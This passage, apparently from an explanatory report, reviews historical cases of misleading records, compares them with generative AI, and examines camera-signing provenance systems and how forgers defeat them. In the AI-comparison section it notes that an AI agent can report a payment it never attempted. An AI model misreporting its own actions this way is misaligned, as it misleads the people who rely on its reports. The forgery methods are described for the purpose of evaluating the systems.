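The leak continued for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a second valve further down the pipe. One of them later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it. The supervisor had not spent two hours explaining away the readings, and may have found it easier to see what they had in common. By then the core had lost much of its water, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again, and the clean-up took until 1993 and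 cost about a billion dollars.

The commission called the operators' actions the main reason a small fault became a serious accident, but also blamed their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Given these failings, it was convinced that such an accident "was eventually inevitable". US regulators later required an indication of the relief valve's actual position, from a sensor on the valve or a measurement of flow in the pipe beyond it.

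### The Antarctic ozone loss, 1985

Many textbooks present the discovery of the ozone hole as a warning about computers. In this version, British scientists using an old ground instrument found that ozone, the gas that shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light, was disappearing over Antarctica each spring. NASA's satellite, in this account, had missed the loss because its software deleted readings judged implausibly low.

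NASA's software did not delete the low Antarctic ozone readings. Pukelsheim (1990), a statistician who tried to trace the story that it did, printed a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. McPeters traced the mistaken story to a television interview in which a NASA colleague, who was not working on the ozone data at the time, gave a wrong answer.

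The satellite instrument measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. Software converted these measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that these profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where one unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick. The software could not reliably process readings far outside this range. It flagged anything below 180 units as a possible error but kept the data, which was reasonable because no reliable measurement had ever been that low.

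Automatic filtering software sets aside observations that do not resemble earlier ones. This removes many real errors, but it will also set aside the first signs of something new.

NASA was running about nine months behind, so it did not process the October 1983 readings until the middle of 1984. The team then saw a sudden jump in flagged readings, ruled out a fault in the satellite and looked for ground truth. The only Antarctic ground data it had came from an instrument at the South Pole, which had recorded about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The ground data were wrong because the operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

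A British instrument at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, measured ozone correctly, but the British Antarctic Survey did not send its readings to the world ozone archive that NASA used. Jonathan Shanklin, a scientist at the Survey, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of about 200 units. The letter went to a NASA centre that did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone forwarded it to the centre that did. That centre had not yet processed the satellite data anyway.

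In October 1984 new readings from the South Pole confirmed the low satellite values, and in December the NASA team submitted a summary for a conference. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published the Halley Bay results first, in May 1985, 19 months after the low readings. NASA's map, presented that August, showed that the ozone loss covered much of the continent, which could not have been established with readings from a single station.

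In an interview quoted under *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017), Farman said the software had flagged about 70% of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters, who were defending their own work, say the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The December 1984 conference summary supports their account, because it came five months before the British paper. Farman's practical advice holds either way. A system that sets data aside should report how much, and someone should read that number.

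The delay probably did little harm. Gavin Schmidt thinks that if Farman had not found the ozone loss, NASA, the South Pole group or Japanese scientists, who had recorded low values at their own station in 1982, would soon have done so. The case also shows that ground truth can mislead, since an operating error at one ground station made correct satellite data look wrong. A second station's readings would have helped if NASA had been able to see them.

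### The bodies at Timişoara, 1989

In December 1989 security forces shot demonstrators in the Romanian city of Timişoara, where the revolution against the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu had begun. Because the border was closed, foreign news agencies relied on travellers, telephone calls and one another. Szabo (2014), in *Mass-media și misterul celor „4 632“ de morţi de la Timișoara*, traces how the reported death toll grew from hundreds to thousands within days. On 22 December the agencies were reporting 4,632 dead. A refugee gave Hungarian television journalists a similar figure by telephone. They doubted it but broadcast it because they expected the worst of the secret police.

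After the border opened, camera crews filmed naked bodies on the ground in the city's paupers' cemetery, one with its feet bound in wire and one with a dead baby on it. Viewers around the world took them for victims of the massacre. The place and the bodies were real, but these people had died before the protests, and local residents had just dug them up. The footage was a misdescribed scene, meaning a true recording with a false account of what it shows.

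The condition of the bodies gave a reporter reason to doubt the account within a day. John Sweeney counted 19 corpses there on 23 December. Eight had stitches in their stomachs, perhaps from autopsies, and others had decomposed too far for people killed the previous Sunday. Sweeney recalled that the newspaper gave this report a small space on page three, in an article quoted in Hall's *Revisiting the Myths of the Revolution. Part II* (2013). The correction was not generally accepted until late January, according to a retrospective in the International Business Times.

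Witnesses quoted by Hall say that families looking for missing relatives dug up the bodies. One of these witnesses, Virgil Boţoc, was looking for his 13-year-old daughter Luminiţa. Families searched wherever they could because they did not know that officials had taken about 40 bodies from the hospital morgue and burned them in Bucharest to hide the killings. Many later corrections of the story wrongly say that propagandists dug up the bodies to deceive the world. Szabo adds that the wire was not a sign of torture, because cemetery workers had used it to handle the corpses.

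There had been a real massacre. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Romanian Secret Police on Trial* (1990) reports that officials gave a toll of 94 dead and 23 missing at the trial of those accused of stealing the bodies. Szabo cites official documents that record 107 deaths. The reported toll of 4,632 was more than forty times too high, but someone who learned only that the cemetery pictures were "fake" could easily conclude that nobody had died.

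In mid-January searchers opened a mass grave in another cemetery and found real victims, among them Luminiţa Boţoc. According to Szabo, only two or three publications took notice. Journalists were now wary of such pictures, and the families of actual victims suffered because of the earlier mistake. People could still use the mistake to deny other atrocities more than two decades later. In 2013 a retired French general cited Timişoara when he suggested that reports of a chemical attack in Syria might be manipulation.

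### Scanners that changed numbers, 2013

On 24 July 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, was looking at a scanned building plan that labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. The paper original had different numbers. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* traces the error to the office scanner.

To make files smaller, the Xerox software cut each scanned page into small patches, grouped patches that looked alike, and stored one patch from each group to use in place of the others. If it matched a small 6 to an 8, it replaced the 6 with a sharp 8, without the blur people might expect in a scan. In a table of costs, 65 became 85. Text recognition did not cause the errors, because Kriesel had switched it off, and some of the affected digits were perfectly legible on paper.

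The image format, JBIG2, allows a safer method, in which the software also stores the differences between each patch and its replacement so that a reader can restore the original. Xerox's software seems to have left out this step, so the saved file no longer contained the shape of the original digit.

This failure can be called plausible substitution. A reader who sees a smudge on a photocopy normally goes back to the original, but these errors were well-formed numbers that fitted their surroundings, so the reader had no reason to check. Kriesel noticed the errors in the building plan because the room sizes made no sense together, and those in the cost table because its numbers should have been in ascending order. The same errors would probably have gone unnoticed in a list of unrelated numbers.

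Xerox's support staff were amazed, but a vice-president then told Kriesel that the company knew the "normal" compression setting could cause such substitutions, and that the manual mentioned them. Xerox recommended its factory settings as safe. Kriesel reproduced the error with the recommended compression too, and on 12 August Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could affect all compression modes. It released the first patches ten days later.

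Reseller data suggested that hundreds of thousands of machines were in use, and nobody can now say how many invoices, plans or medical records contain wrong digits. Companies that threw away the paper after scanning cannot check their scans against the originals. Kriesel wrote that Germany's federal office for information security banned the format for archives in March 2015.

### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

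From around 2000, the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, to record transactions at its branches. Most branches were run by self-employed sub-postmasters, who had to make up the difference if they held less cash than Horizon's records showed. The Post Office took these shortfalls as evidence of theft or carelessness, and prosecuted many sub-postmasters.

Anyone can count the cash in a branch, but that checks only one side of the comparison with the Horizon accounting system. In 2015 a fault at a Scottish branch recorded a single £8,000 delivery of cash four times. However carefully the staff counted, they would find £24,000 less than Horizon showed. To prove that the missing money had never existed, they needed the underlying transaction records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. The Post Office told many of those who complained that nobody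 else was having trouble, which left them doubting their own competence or their staff's honesty.

In this case, when a computer's account and a person's account disagreed, the Post Office and many courts assumed that the person was wrong. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty in the hope of avoiding prison, and their pleas must have made the system look more reliable. The section "Confirming people and testimony in person" covers the current law on computer evidence.

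Overturning the presumption took about 20 years and a lawsuit by 555 people. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, after hearing experts on Fujitsu's error logs and a former Fujitsu engineer who described how staff could change branch accounts remotely. The people who ran the system therefore had much of the evidence all along. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. Its replacement, introduced in 2010, also had bugs. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*.

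About 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Others lost their savings, homes or reputations without going to court. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) covers these harms and compensation. At least 13 people are thought to have taken their own lives, and at least 59 more considered it, as summarised in Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

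### The panic of 1938

Stories about mass deception need checking as well. On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, in which simulated news bulletins describe a Martian invasion. The next morning's *New York Times*, reprinted in The Old Radio Times' *75th War of the Worlds Anniversary issue* (2013), reported a "wave of mass hysteria" among thousands of listeners. Textbooks have long repeated the story as proof that a realistic broadcast can make a nation panic.

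The evidence that the *War of the Worlds* radio play caused mass panic is weak. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that night and found only 2% listening to the play, according to WNYC's *75 Years Ago, 'War Of The Worlds' Started A Panic* (2013). The historian A. Brad Schwartz later read 1,974 surviving letters about the broadcast. Reason's *Fake News and False Memories* reports that six described fleeing their homes and another 13 writers had been ready to go. Letter-writers are not a fair sample of listeners, but people who had fled would have had good reason to write. Pooley and Socolow's *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (2018) estimates that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 Americans fled outside.

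Some listeners to the *War of the Worlds* broadcast were frightened. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that 1.2 million of six million listeners were "frightened" or "disturbed", but neither word means that they panicked. BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011) points out that newspapers extrapolated from scattered anecdotes, and that they had a motive to do so because radio was beginning to compete with them for news and advertising. Cantril's 1940 book then gave the story of a panic academic authority.

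The newspapers treated a striking fake as proof that the public believed it. The same mistake is easy to make with a deepfake that has ten million views, since many viewers may have laughed at it or shared it as an example of a fake. To find out how many people it deceived, someone has to ask the viewers or look at what they did.

### How far these cases resemble generative AI

The Xerox scanners are the closest match. Their software replaced what was on the page with something that looked right, much as the Pixel's long zoom does with blurred detail. But the scanner could only reuse shapes from the same document, so it could change the stated size of a room but not add a room to the plan, whereas a generative model can draw the whole building. Xerox could fix its machines by removing the pattern matching, but a generative model's purpose is to fill in plausible detail.

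Like NASA's filter, such models rely on what was normal in the past, so an image model may smooth away a real crack. NASA's software marked the odd readings and kept them, so the scientists could reprocess them. A finished photograph usually has no such marks, and the owner may not have the original sensor data.

Operators of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software, can run into the problem of the Three Mile Island lamp, which indicated the command sent to a valve, not the valve's position. An agent's message that it has paid a bill may mean only that it sent the instruction, so the bank statement is better evidence. The message is also weaker evidence than the lamp was, because the lamp reliably indicated the command, while a language model can report a payment it never attempted.

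Horizon is a warning about how institutions treat the output of any machine. Its errors came from ordinary bugs, and experts could eventually trace many of them through logs. A language model's mistakes are harder to trace, because nobody can yet tell from its billions of internal numbers why it produced a particular sentence. An institution that uses such a model's output to accuse people would need to keep the records the model used and let the accused see them.

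Chinese officials exaggerated harvest figures in 1959 without any software. The nearest modern equivalent is a social media feed that pays people for the attention their posts get, which rewards spectacular fakes. The comparison is limited, because a county official who refused to exaggerate risked punishment, while someone who declines to post a fake usually loses only a little money or attention.

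Timişoara is the case least like generative AI, because no one had to fabricate anything in the pictures. If the camera crews had used cameras that sign their recordings, the signatures would have been valid and the time and place correct, even though the bodies were not those of the victims they were presented as.

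## Signing a photograph at the moment of capture

A camera that signs each picture at capture can offer evidence that a sensor captured the picture and that nobody has altered it since. Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed such a camera in 1993. It would sign pictures with a secret key that the manufacturer had put inside it.

Canon and Nikon later built similar checks into some of their professional cameras. ElcomSoft, a Russian security company, produced forged pictures that passed Canon's check in 2010 and Nikon's in 2011. Camera makers now keep the signing keys in chips that make them hard to copy. But even if nobody can steal the key, the camera will still sign a fake that is inserted before the signing step, so it matters how early the camera signs. Google, Sony, Nikon and Leica sign the finished picture. Apple, which entered the field in September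 2026, signs the sensor's raw measurements.

### Signing the finished picture

Google, Sony, Nikon and Leica follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard describes how to attach signed records, called Content Credentials, that show where a file came from and how it has been changed. Leica released the first camera that made them, the M11-P, in 2023.

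Each pixel on an ordinary sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only one colour. The camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing, and then adjusts the brightness, reduces noise and compresses the file. An app or processor hashes and signs the file only after these steps. The advantage of signing this late is that the signature covers a file anyone can view.

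*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) presents Google's Pixel 10 phones as the first to attach Content Credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app. Before Google's servers issue a certificate, they check an attestation, a signed statement from the phone about its own state, such as whether it runs its maker's own system software and has the latest security update. Signing also relies on a separate security chip, the Titan M2, according to Google (2025). The C2PA gave the camera app Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating it had defined. In May 2026 Google announced that Content Credentials would also cover video from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026).

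Sony charges $24.99 a year for its *Camera Authenticity Solution* licence, which lets supported cameras sign pictures. As of December 2026, it covers still pictures but not video. Photographers can also order a "Camera Verify" report, a web page that shows how the camera took the picture and whatever else the photographer chooses to disclose. One report a month is free, and 30 cost $7.99 a month. A newspaper can easily afford this, but it may put off someone who only occasionally photographs something that matters.

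When Apple published its own design, it objected to signing this late. According to Apple (2026), an attacker could insert false pixel data on the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take control of the phone's operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it, and in both cases the signature would be valid. The argument is sound, although Apple has a commercial interest in finding fault with its rivals.

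### Apple's two signatures

Signing the raw measurements closes that gap, but raw data need demosaicing and other processing to become a proper picture, and the signature doesn't cover the result. In Apple's system, the phone therefore makes a signed "digital negative", and Apple's servers later develop it into a viewable picture, which Apple calls a reference image. The user's ordinary photo stays beside it and remains editable.

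Each sensor generates a secret key and a public key when it first starts up on the production line. Apple says the sensor never releases the secret key. Apple certifies the public key. The phone's Secure Enclave, a processor that handles keys separately from the main system, has its own key. Apple then signs a manifest that records which sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, so its servers can later detect whether a sensor has been moved to another phone.

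To take a reference image, the user turns on the feature in the settings and selects a special camera mode. The sensor restarts in this mode, which prevents its own software from changing the pixels. The sensor does no demosaicing, tone adjustment or compression, and it signs the measurements before they leave it. Whoever controls the phone's operating system can still delete the data or refuse to pass them on, but cannot alter them without invalidating the signature.

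Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the two signatures in simplified form, which in slightly different notation is:

σ_S = Sign(K_S, R ‖ h)

σ_E = Sign(K_E, H(σ_S) ‖ M)

K_S is the sensor's secret key and K_E is the Secure Enclave's. R stands for all the raw pixel values, H is a hash function, and h is a hash of timestamp and manifest data. M contains the camera settings that do not come from the sensor, such as focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom. The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

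The four-pixel picture from the first section, with values 12, 200, 45 and 7, shows what the first formula does. Suppose h is 9. The toy hash treats it as a fifth value and adds 5×9 to the earlier total of 575, which gives 620, or 26 after dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Signing 26 with the secret key 7 gives 5, and raising 5 to the third power brings back 26. If someone replaces the time information so that h becomes 10, the total is 625 and the hash is 31, so the signature fails even though every pixel is the same. (Apple's sensors use a different signature method, ECDSA, but the reasoning is the same.)

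The second signature, made by the Secure Enclave, covers a hash of the sensor's signature, so it is valid only for that photograph. Without this link, someone could attach one photograph's settings to another, for example to make a tightly cropped picture look like a full view.

### The earliest and latest possible time

To avoid relying on the phone's own clock, Apple has the phone fetch a signed timestamp from its service about every 15 minutes on average and keep the latest one. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the sensor signs data derived from this timestamp together with the pixels. This shows that the sensor signed after Apple issued the timestamp. After the capture, the phone requests a second timestamp, which gives the latest time the photo could have been taken.

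Suppose an engineer's phone fetches a timestamp at 00:52, takes a picture of the pier at 01:05 and fetches its second timestamp at 01:06. The timestamps prove that the picture was taken within a 14-minute window. If the phone had no reception from 18:00 to 09:00 the next morning, a picture taken that night would have a 15-hour window. An owner who wants to obscure the time can keep the phone offline, but this widens the window without excluding the true time. Anyone relying on the picture should therefore check the width of the window as well as its dates.

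*Apple Reference Image* (Rechsteiner, 2026) explains that when Apple can't verify the earlier timestamp, it uses 31 March 2026 instead, because the feature did not exist before then. A picture with that date could be months old. Neither timestamp gives a location, and Gregory notes that Apple chose not to rely on location data, which can be wrong and can endanger the photographer.

Google's Pixel 10 can instead timestamp a picture itself when offline. This can give a narrower window than Apple's when the phone has been offline for a long time, but only if its clock can be trusted. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, the security researcher Buchanan (2026) is highly sceptical of this feature but has not yet evaluated it.

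### Development, the final signature and revocation

The owner can keep a digital negative on the phone indefinitely or pass it on undeveloped. To turn it into a reference image, the phone uploads the whole negative, including the raw pixels, to Private Cloud Compute. Apple designed these servers so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data on them. Before sending anything, the phone checks an attestation from the server and confirms that the server's software appears in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove them unnoticed.

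The server checks both signatures, the timestamps and the manifest. A neural network then calculates a confidence score for whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of data from a real Apple sensor. If the negative passes, the server carries out the demosaicing and other steps that the sensor left out, and produces an ordinary JPEG file. Outside experts can examine the software that does this processing to see whether it invents detail, as the Pixel's long zoom does, but they can't examine the neural network, because Apple keeps its workings private. Gregory finds this secrecy defensible, since publishing a fraud check makes it easier to evade, but outsiders then have to rely on Apple to say how often the network is wrong.

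Apple's signing service adds the final signature, which combines RSA, using a 3,072-bit key, with ML-DSA-87, a newer method that should also withstand quantum computers. This matters because a court or historian may need to check a picture decades from now, when RSA may no longer be safe. Apple signs every reference image, so the signature does not identify the photographer.

After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it. Anyone who expects a dispute should save the negative, because it contains the measurements themselves, which an expert who doubts the developed picture will want to see.

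Apple also acknowledges that "no security system is perfect" and describes a system for revoking a single photo or all photos from one sensor (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). A revoked photo's signature is still mathematically correct, but the signer no longer vouches for it. According to Gregory, Apple can revoke a sensor's pictures if a series of them drifts too far from what such a sensor should physically produce. Revocation only works if viewers check for it, so a newsroom that verified a reference image when it arrived should check it again before publishing.

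### Forged pictures with valid signatures

In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, after a photographer got a Z6III to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon acknowledged the fault, and its response was about as strong as possible. But honest photographers who had used the service also lost the benefit of their signatures, because a certificate cannot show which of the pictures signed with it are genuine.

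In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture and a video that both carried valid credentials from Google's Pixel camera app (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). Buchanan had chosen the Pixel for its top security rating. YouTube, which Google owns, labelled the video as captured with a camera. Buchanan noted the same day that Google appeared to have removed the label, presumably by hand. The removal affected only that video's label, not the credentials.

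Buchanan says the relevant parties had received reports of the underlying problems at least 90 days earlier. As Buchanan describes Google's reasoning, Google fixes known flaws through updates, and the servers that issue certificates can refuse phones that lack them. This is a reasonable defence against an amateur with an old phone. But Buchanan argues that flaws now appear faster than Google can distribute fixes, that governments and well-funded companies keep private stocks of them, and that updates can't realistically repair some of the weaknesses. The rating is therefore poor protection against the forgers whose work would do the most harm. It's harder to say how many people would bother to forge a photo for an insurance claim.

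In October 2026 Buchanan also published a picture that had been altered after the event it concerned but still carried valid credentials and a valid earlier timestamp from an independent service. The timestamp service had worked correctly, and the checking tools Buchanan tried flagged nothing unusual. Buchanan says the C2PA standard already mentions the weakness. The proposed remedy is for the C2PA to tighten the standard's rules and require verification tools to enforce them, which Buchanan does not expect to be easy. Unlike a flaw in one company's phones, this one can affect anyone who relies on the standard until the tools change.

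Suppose the bridge inspector starts with the same odds as before and 10% of genuine clips are signed. A signed clip then makes the worker's story more likely than not as long as no more than about 6% of forgeries carry a valid signature. The earlier calculation assumed 0.5%. A few capable forgers are enough to reach 6% if they choose signed formats because people trust them. An inspector can limit the damage by judging each camera maker's signatures separately, so that a forged Pixel picture doesn't reduce the value of a Sony picture as evidence.

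Before Apple's launch, Buchanan suspected that Apple's control over both hardware and software would give it a significant advantage. Apple's design means that viewers don't have to trust the operating system, at least for the pixels. But outsiders have had less than three months to look for flaws in it, while the Pixel 10 had been out for about a year when Buchanan published the forgeries. Buchanan also expected forgers to take the easier route of photographing screens.

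### Pictures of screens

Rephotographing means photographing a screen or print so that a genuine camera signs an image of a fake scene. It doesn't require a stolen key or altered software. The sensor records the light that reaches it, and every signature that follows is correct. Signing earlier doesn't help, because the fake scene is already in front of the camera when the sensor records it.

Developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the feature's design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, writes that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis checks for pictures of screens, though specialist camera apps have done so for some time. The confidence score may not catch them, because Apple describes it as a test of whether data have the characteristics of a real sensor's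 output, and a photograph of a screen has those characteristics.

Sony does have a check for this. Its cameras record information during capture that lets Sony verify "a real, three-dimensional subject" and tell it from a flat picture on a screen. Sony's product page leaves out how the camera measures depth, but a common method compares the light that arrives through the left and right halves of the lens. The two halves see the scene from slightly different positions, as a person's two eyes do. An object at the distance on which the lens is focused appears in the same place in both views, and anything nearer or further away is shifted. The size of the shift on the sensor is roughly

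b × f × (1/d₀ − 1/d)

where b is the distance between the two viewpoints within the lens, f is the focal length, d₀ is the distance in focus and d is the distance of the object.

A camera with a focal length of 50 mm and viewpoints 10 mm apart might be focused on an engineer 2 metres away. The image of a wall 4 metres away would then shift between viewpoints by 500 × (1/2,000 − 1/4,000), or 0.125 mm. If each pixel is 0.005 mm wide, the shift is 25 pixels, which a camera can measure easily. If the engineer and the wall are only a picture on a screen 2 metres away, neither shifts. A tilted screen produces some shift, but it changes evenly from one side to the other and does not follow the engineer's outline.

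The method works less well at a distance. If the same lens is focused on a bridge pier 100 metres away, a second pier at 200 metres shifts by only 0.0025 mm, or half a pixel, so by this measure the bridge is almost as flat as a screen. The focus setting is still a clue, since few screens are large enough to fill the view from 100 metres. But a depth check like this is much more useful for a picture of a person, a room or a damaged wall than for a landscape. Anyone relying on one should test it on the kind of scene they expect to receive.

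A recipient without a depth check can ask the photographer for more pictures from different positions. If the photographer takes two steps to the left, the near pier should shift relative to the far one, and a forger would need fakes that are consistent with each other for every position. This works only if the photographer is still at the scene and willing to take more pictures.

### Staged scenes

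A depth check can't detect a staged scene, because the objects in it are solid. Someone who wants a bridge closed can draw a crack on a pier with charcoal and photograph it with a Sony camera, and the picture will pass both the signature check and the depth check. A genuine photograph of damage to a different bridge will also pass both checks.

In their detailed material, the companies are fairly open that signing a photograph does not authenticate the scene itself. Sony states that its report "does not verify whether what the photo is claimed to show is true". Apple guarantees that a reference image is a real photograph, captured by a real iPhone sensor in a specific period, and Rechsteiner stresses that this proves where the picture came from, not that the scene was genuine. But Apple's paper begins with photographs whose essential role is to prove that something happened, and a reader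 could easily take the feature to provide that proof. The feature is still useful in a more limited way. If an investigator can show that a scene was staged, the signed time window helps establish when, and the photographer can no longer blame editing software for what the picture shows.

### What the photographer reveals

A signature that names the photographer can be valuable to a news agency but dangerous to someone who photographs soldiers. In August 2026, Masnick quoted an example from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker who enters her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA software that her distributors require. If she later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and sends it to reporters anonymously, the record attached to the footage could reveal who she is, even though she never used AI.

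Apple criticises C2PA systems, saying they can tie a picture to a device or person, but this does not apply to all of them. Google uses a new certificate for every Pixel photo, so two pictures from the same phone share no key, and its attestation is meant to verify the phone without identifying the user. Apple signs every reference image itself, so its signatures similarly don't let outsiders tie a picture to a device or person.

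The two approaches differ in how they can respond to a forgery. If Google really cannot connect a phone's pictures to one another, it also can't revoke all the pictures from a tampered phone. Apple says it can revoke everything from one sensor, which presumably requires some record connecting the pictures. According to Husain and Nguyen's summary of Apple's privacy notice, sensor identifiers and some photo metadata go to Apple, which may keep some records, such as photo IDs, after a user turns the feature off. The public can't link two reference images from the same phone, but Apple, or a government that can compel Apple, might be able to.

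Husain and Nguyen are mainly concerned with what the server could do with the picture. Encryption protects the raw pixels on their way to Apple's servers, but the software that develops the photograph has to read them. The phone can verify which program is running there, but not what else that program does. To show this, they built a small model of the system with two server programs. One processed a photograph and returned it. The other returned exactly the same file but also kept a gradient, a set of corrections that a neural network would use to learn from the picture.

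A gradient can contain a copy of the picture. In the simple network that Husain and Nguyen used, the correction for each pixel is the pixel's value multiplied by one other number, which the program also kept. If that number is 0.01, the four-pixel picture with values 12, 200, 45 and 7 gives 0.12, 2.00, 0.45 and 0.07, and dividing each by 0.01 recovers the original values. Both programs passed all the checks across 27 photographs, and the kept data, about 48 kilobytes per photograph, were enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of each picture almost perfectly.

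The experiment did not touch Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains its models on these pictures. They put the snooping program on the approved list themselves, so it was bound to pass. Apple would have to approve and publish such a program, and outside researchers might then find the extra code. That is a real deterrent, but it depends on researchers inspecting what Apple publishes. Husain and Nguyen point out that Apple can delay publishing some software for up to 90 days, and that other researchers could not confirm that Apple's published source code matched the software it shipped. Apple's promise that nobody can see the pictures therefore depends on inspection and on Apple's conduct as well as on cryptography. A photographer who can't accept that can leave the negative undeveloped on the phone, but it is then much less useful to anyone else.

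### Relying on one company

Apple certifies the sensors, runs the timestamp service, approves the developing software, signs the result and decides what to revoke. No other organisation can correct its mistakes in any of these steps. But a single company can fix a fault quickly, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. The C2PA standard has many signers, and anyone can write software to check their signatures, but a careless company on the trusted list can certify fakes that look as trustworthy as a careful company's photographs.

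Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned that Apple's system might not work with anyone else's. Apple (2026) has since partly addressed this concern, saying in its product announcement that other companies' apps can display reference images, but only on Apple's latest operating systems. A picture desk that uses only Windows computers and Android phones would need to buy an Apple device to see the reference image its reporter's iPhone recorded.

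Husain and Nguyen list several designs that would require less trust in Apple. Phones could develop the negative themselves, but the software would have to stay secure even on a phone that someone has taken over. Several independent organisations could each develop the same negative and compare the results, but each would then see the picture. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data, would avoid both problems but currently takes too much computing power to be practical for photographs. Having several organisations develop the negative seems the most realistic option for pictures that will become public anyway, such as evidence of a war crime.

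Many people can't use Apple's feature. It works only with the main camera of two phones, the cheaper of which starts at $1,199. The Next Web's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro has variable aperture, and no Siri AI* reports that users in the European Union could not capture reference images at launch. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports that Apple also restricted the feature in China.

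The lack of a reference image is almost no evidence against a photo, because few people have the right iPhone and those who do must select the mode before taking the picture. The Pixel 10 signs every photo from its camera app, so a file that supposedly came straight from that phone but has no credentials deserves some suspicion, unless an app or website removed them.

| Design | What a valid result supports | What it depends on | What it leaves open |
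|---|---|---|---|
| Signed finished picture (Google, Nikon, Leica) | A certified camera signed this picture, and nobody has altered it since | Sound camera software, careful issuing of certificates, and strict verification tools | False data inserted before signing, pictures of screens, staged scenes |
| Signed finished picture with a depth check (Sony) | The same, and the subject was three-dimensional | The same, and a depth measurement that works at the subject's distance | False data inserted before signing, staged scenes, all video |
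| Signed raw data (Apple Reference Image) | An iPhone sensor recorded this light within a stated period, and Apple developed the data without altering the scene | The security of the sensor and its key, and the correctness and honesty of Apple's servers | Pictures of screens, staged scenes, location, and how much Apple can learn about the photographer |

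## Carrying the record from camera to viewer

A camera's signature helps only people who receive it along with the picture. A news photograph passes through an editor's software, a website's servers and often a social network before most readers see it, and any of these can change the file or discard the record attached to it. The C2PA designed Content Credentials to carry the record through such changes, but this works only if each company that handles the file supports them.

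### The parts of a Content Credential

C2PA (2025) divides a Content Credential into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a camera captured it or that someone cropped it. The claim lists the assertions and connects them to the signer, and the claim signature is a digital signature on the claim. The standard defines 20 types of assertion, and organisations can add their own. Every credential needs at least an assertion that lists actions, such as "created", "edited" or "published", and a hard binding, which contains a hash that ties the record to the file.

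The four-pixel picture from the first section has a hash of 14, which is stored in the hard binding. Suppose the statement "captured by a camera" has a hash of 8. The claim lists both numbers, and its own toy hash is 1×14 + 2×8 = 30. Signing 30 with the secret key 7 gives the claim signature, 24. If someone brightens the third pixel, the picture's hash becomes 17. If they also change the 14 in the record to 17, the claim's hash becomes 0 and the signature check fails.

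The signature protects the statements from later changes but does not make them true. C2PA explains that a check covers only whether the record is well formed, intact and from a known signer. If an approved program wrongly records a generated picture as a camera photograph, the record will still pass the check.

Links to earlier versions are assertions too. The standard calls these versions ingredients. An ingredient can be the picture that someone edited, a clip inside a longer video, or the prompt given to an image generator. The new file usually doesn't include the original picture, so a later viewer can't check the original against its hash. The editing software checks the original when it adds the link and records the result. The viewer has to trust that record unless somebody kept the original file.

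Archives also have to deal with certificates that expire. Suppose a camera's certificate expires at the end of 2027. A picture the camera signed in 2026 will fail the check in 2028, even though the picture hasn't changed, unless the archive or someone else adds a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires.

Checking software decides which signers to accept by using the C2PA Trust List of organisations that may issue certificates. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that a checking tool can report a credential as "valid" or "trusted". "Valid" means that nobody has altered the record or the picture since signing. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate also came from an organisation on the list. Anyone can make a key and a certificate for it, so a forger can produce a "valid" credential in any name. A newsroom that tells its staff to look for a valid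 credential should make sure they know the difference.

### One photograph from the camera to a repost

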